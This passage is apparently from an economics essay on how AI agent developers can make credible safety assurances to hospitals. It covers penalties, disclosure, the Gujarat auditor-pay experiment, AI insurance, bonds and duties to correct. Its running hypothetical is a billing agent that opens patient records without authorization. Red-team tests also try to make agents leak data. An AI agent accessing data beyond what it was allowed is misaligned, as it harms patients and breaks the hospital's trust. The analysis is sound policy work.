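Raising *q* and *L* can deter true assurances as well as false ones. If courts awarded hospitals five times their loss, the safer seller would expect to pay $25,000 a year for a warranty that brings in $20,000, and would stop offering it. The same would happen if courts often blamed its agent for other people's mistakes. Penalties work best when they deter the riskier seller but not the safer one, which here requires an expected payment of between $2 million and $20 million per incident.

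A company can avoid the penalty for a false statement by saying nothing. In theory, though, silence should be hard to sustain if facts can be verified. The developer with the best test results publishes them, so hospitals assume that silent developers did worse. The developer with the next best results then publishes to avoid being grouped with the rest, and this continues until only the worst is silent. Kartik describes this result, which goes back to Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981.

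The argument fails if hospitals don't know that a test exists, or can't tell whether a silent developer ran it. Hospitals could help by all asking developers the same question, such as "How often did outside testers get the agent to open patient records?" If every developer has to answer on the same form, a hospital can learn much more from a blank answer than from a website that doesn't mention the test.

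Vague praise such as "enterprise-grade protection" also keeps *q* close to zero, and it often sells almost as well as a false number.

Developers can also warn too much. If a general warning has no drawback for the seller and may help in court, both sellers will write that their agents "may access data without authorization." The sentence is true of both, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between them. A useful warning gives the rate of unauthorized access or describes actual incidents, and hospitals will mostly get such warnings by asking for them.

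### How Gujarat changed its auditors' pay

Independent auditors could raise *q* by exposing false claims, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting factories had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

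The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

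Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When engineers checked, 59% of plants exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both the old and new rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives caused the change, rather than differences in honesty between firms.

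Factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, nearly all of it at the dirtiest plants, while the share of plants meeting the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened to close plants or cut off their power if they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom if they were only slightly over. Truthful reports changed factories' behavior when a penalty was likely to follow. A candid review of an AI developer may similarly achieve little if no customer or regulator acts on it.

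Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The experiment lasted two years, and they note that the engineers might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform produced $7,300 of benefits per plant for $1,300 of costs.

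Hospitals could try something similar by paying into a fund that randomly assigns testers to agents and has a second team repeat some of the work. This would be harder than auditing pollution, because engineers agree on how to take a pollution reading, whereas two honest teams attacking the same agent may get different results. The second team could still check whether the first ran the tests it described and reported the failures in its logs. For frontier models, random assignment also needs more evaluators than now exist. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, while Anthropic gave six METR employees the access they needed.

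### Insurance and performance warranties

An insurer can pay when a developer can't, which restores *L*. It can also lose its own money if it underestimates *p*, because it has to pay the claims, whereas an auditor keeps its fee even if it approves a dangerous agent.

Ordinary insurance may not cover an AI agent's mistakes. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that conventional policies were never designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and agents are now raising new questions. If the hospital's own agent uses a password it found on the hospital's system, it isn't clear that this counts as a hack. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage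 altogether.

Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes a policy that pays up to 15 million dollars or euros for losses from "defined AI performance failures." Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* advertises an insured warranty that gives sellers a "credible, third-party-backed signal" that their products meet the standards they claim. The company has also raised its liability cover limit to $25 million and includes an independent certification of the AI system in each policy.

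Armilla AI's warranty applies Spence's idea of signaling, but a hospital should check how the warranty defines failure before relying on it. One Armilla customer used a warranty to back the accuracy of a loan model. Accuracy is easy to measure, but a billing agent could meet a similar standard while improperly reading patient records every night.

A hospital may learn more from the price of a seller's insurance than from the fact that the seller is insured. An insurer that knew the risks might charge $7,000 a year for $5 million of cover on the safer agent and $55,000 for the same cover on the riskier one. A hospital that asked both sellers what they paid would have an estimate of each agent's risk from an insurer that loses money if the estimate is wrong.

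This depends on the insurer being able to see how careful the seller is. Shavell showed that if it can't, insurance may make things worse, because a fully insured company pays the same premium whether or not it takes precautions. In his example, an electric utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than if it risked losing its own $200 million.

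AI insurers are trying to solve this in different ways. AIUC combines a safety standard with audits in which testers try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and prices its insurance according to the results (Fortune, 2025). *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk itself. Constant monitoring suits software that changes every few weeks better than an annual audit does. An insurer can also make the seller pay the first part of each loss, say $500,000, so that the seller still has a reason to be careful.

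These policies are small compared with the losses one flaw could cause. A $25 million limit would cover five $5 million incidents, but if a faulty update caused the same loss at each of 1,000 hospitals, it would cover only 0.5% of the $5 billion total. Legislators could require developers to carry more insurance, just as most American states require drivers to be insured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such requirements tend to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their care, and less careful otherwise.

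### Bonds and reputation

A company can also make its promise more credible by posting a bond, which is money it hands over in advance and loses if it breaks the promise. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised its £1,000 bank deposit for much the same reason. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator made about 3% of the plants post bank guarantees against future pollution.

Suppose the hospital company puts $5 million in a bank account it doesn't control. If an independent investigator finds that the agent opened a hospital's records, the bank pays that hospital within 30 days and the company must refill the account. This raises *q* because the hospital doesn't have to sue, and it raises *L* because the company can't spend the money first. If the company could have earned 10% on the money elsewhere, the bond costs it $500,000 a year, or $500 for each of 1,000 hospitals.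 The safer seller would refill the account about once a year, and the riskier one about ten times.

Bonds favor large companies. Shavell (1986) imagines a chemical plant with expected losses of only $100,000 that could cause losses in the millions. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out careful small companies willing to pay the $100,000. Many makers of hospital software are start-ups, and a large bond might leave hospitals with only two or three suppliers.

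A good reputation works like a bond, but without a deposit. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers charge more than their costs and keep quality high to protect their future profits. An established AI developer has a lot of future profit to lose, but this restrains it only if customers hear about its failures and it cares about the future. A start-up with three months' money left may not care, and a developer may not either if it expects whoever builds the most powerful model first to win the whole market.

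### Corrections and candid estimates

A company often learns that an assurance was wrong after it has made the sale. Suppose the safer seller's engineers discover in February that a flaw has raised the risk to 1 in 100. If the company tells a hospital, it may lose the $20,000 premium. If it stays silent and its liability is capped at $200,000, it expects to pay $2,000 a year. A contract can change this by removing the cap for any loss that occurs after the company knew of the flaw and failed to report it, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $50,000 a year.

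The hospital still has to prove what the company knew. If it could prove this only one time in five, and otherwise collected the capped amount, staying silent would cost the company $11,600 on average, again less than the premium. A duty to correct therefore needs to be backed by whistleblower protections or a right to inspect the company's incident records after a loss.

Companies also need to be able to report problems without making their position worse. American aviation has given pilots this kind of protection since 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Regulators give up some penalties but learn about mistakes they would otherwise have missed.

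A similar rule for AI should protect the disclosure without excusing the harm. Otherwise, a developer could escape liability for any harm by admitting to it first. A hospital contract could state that publishing a careful risk estimate or promptly reporting a flaw will not increase the damages the company owes. The company could then tell its customers that a new version had doubled the risk to 1 in 500 without owing more for saying so, but it would still owe $5 million to any hospital whose records the agent opened.
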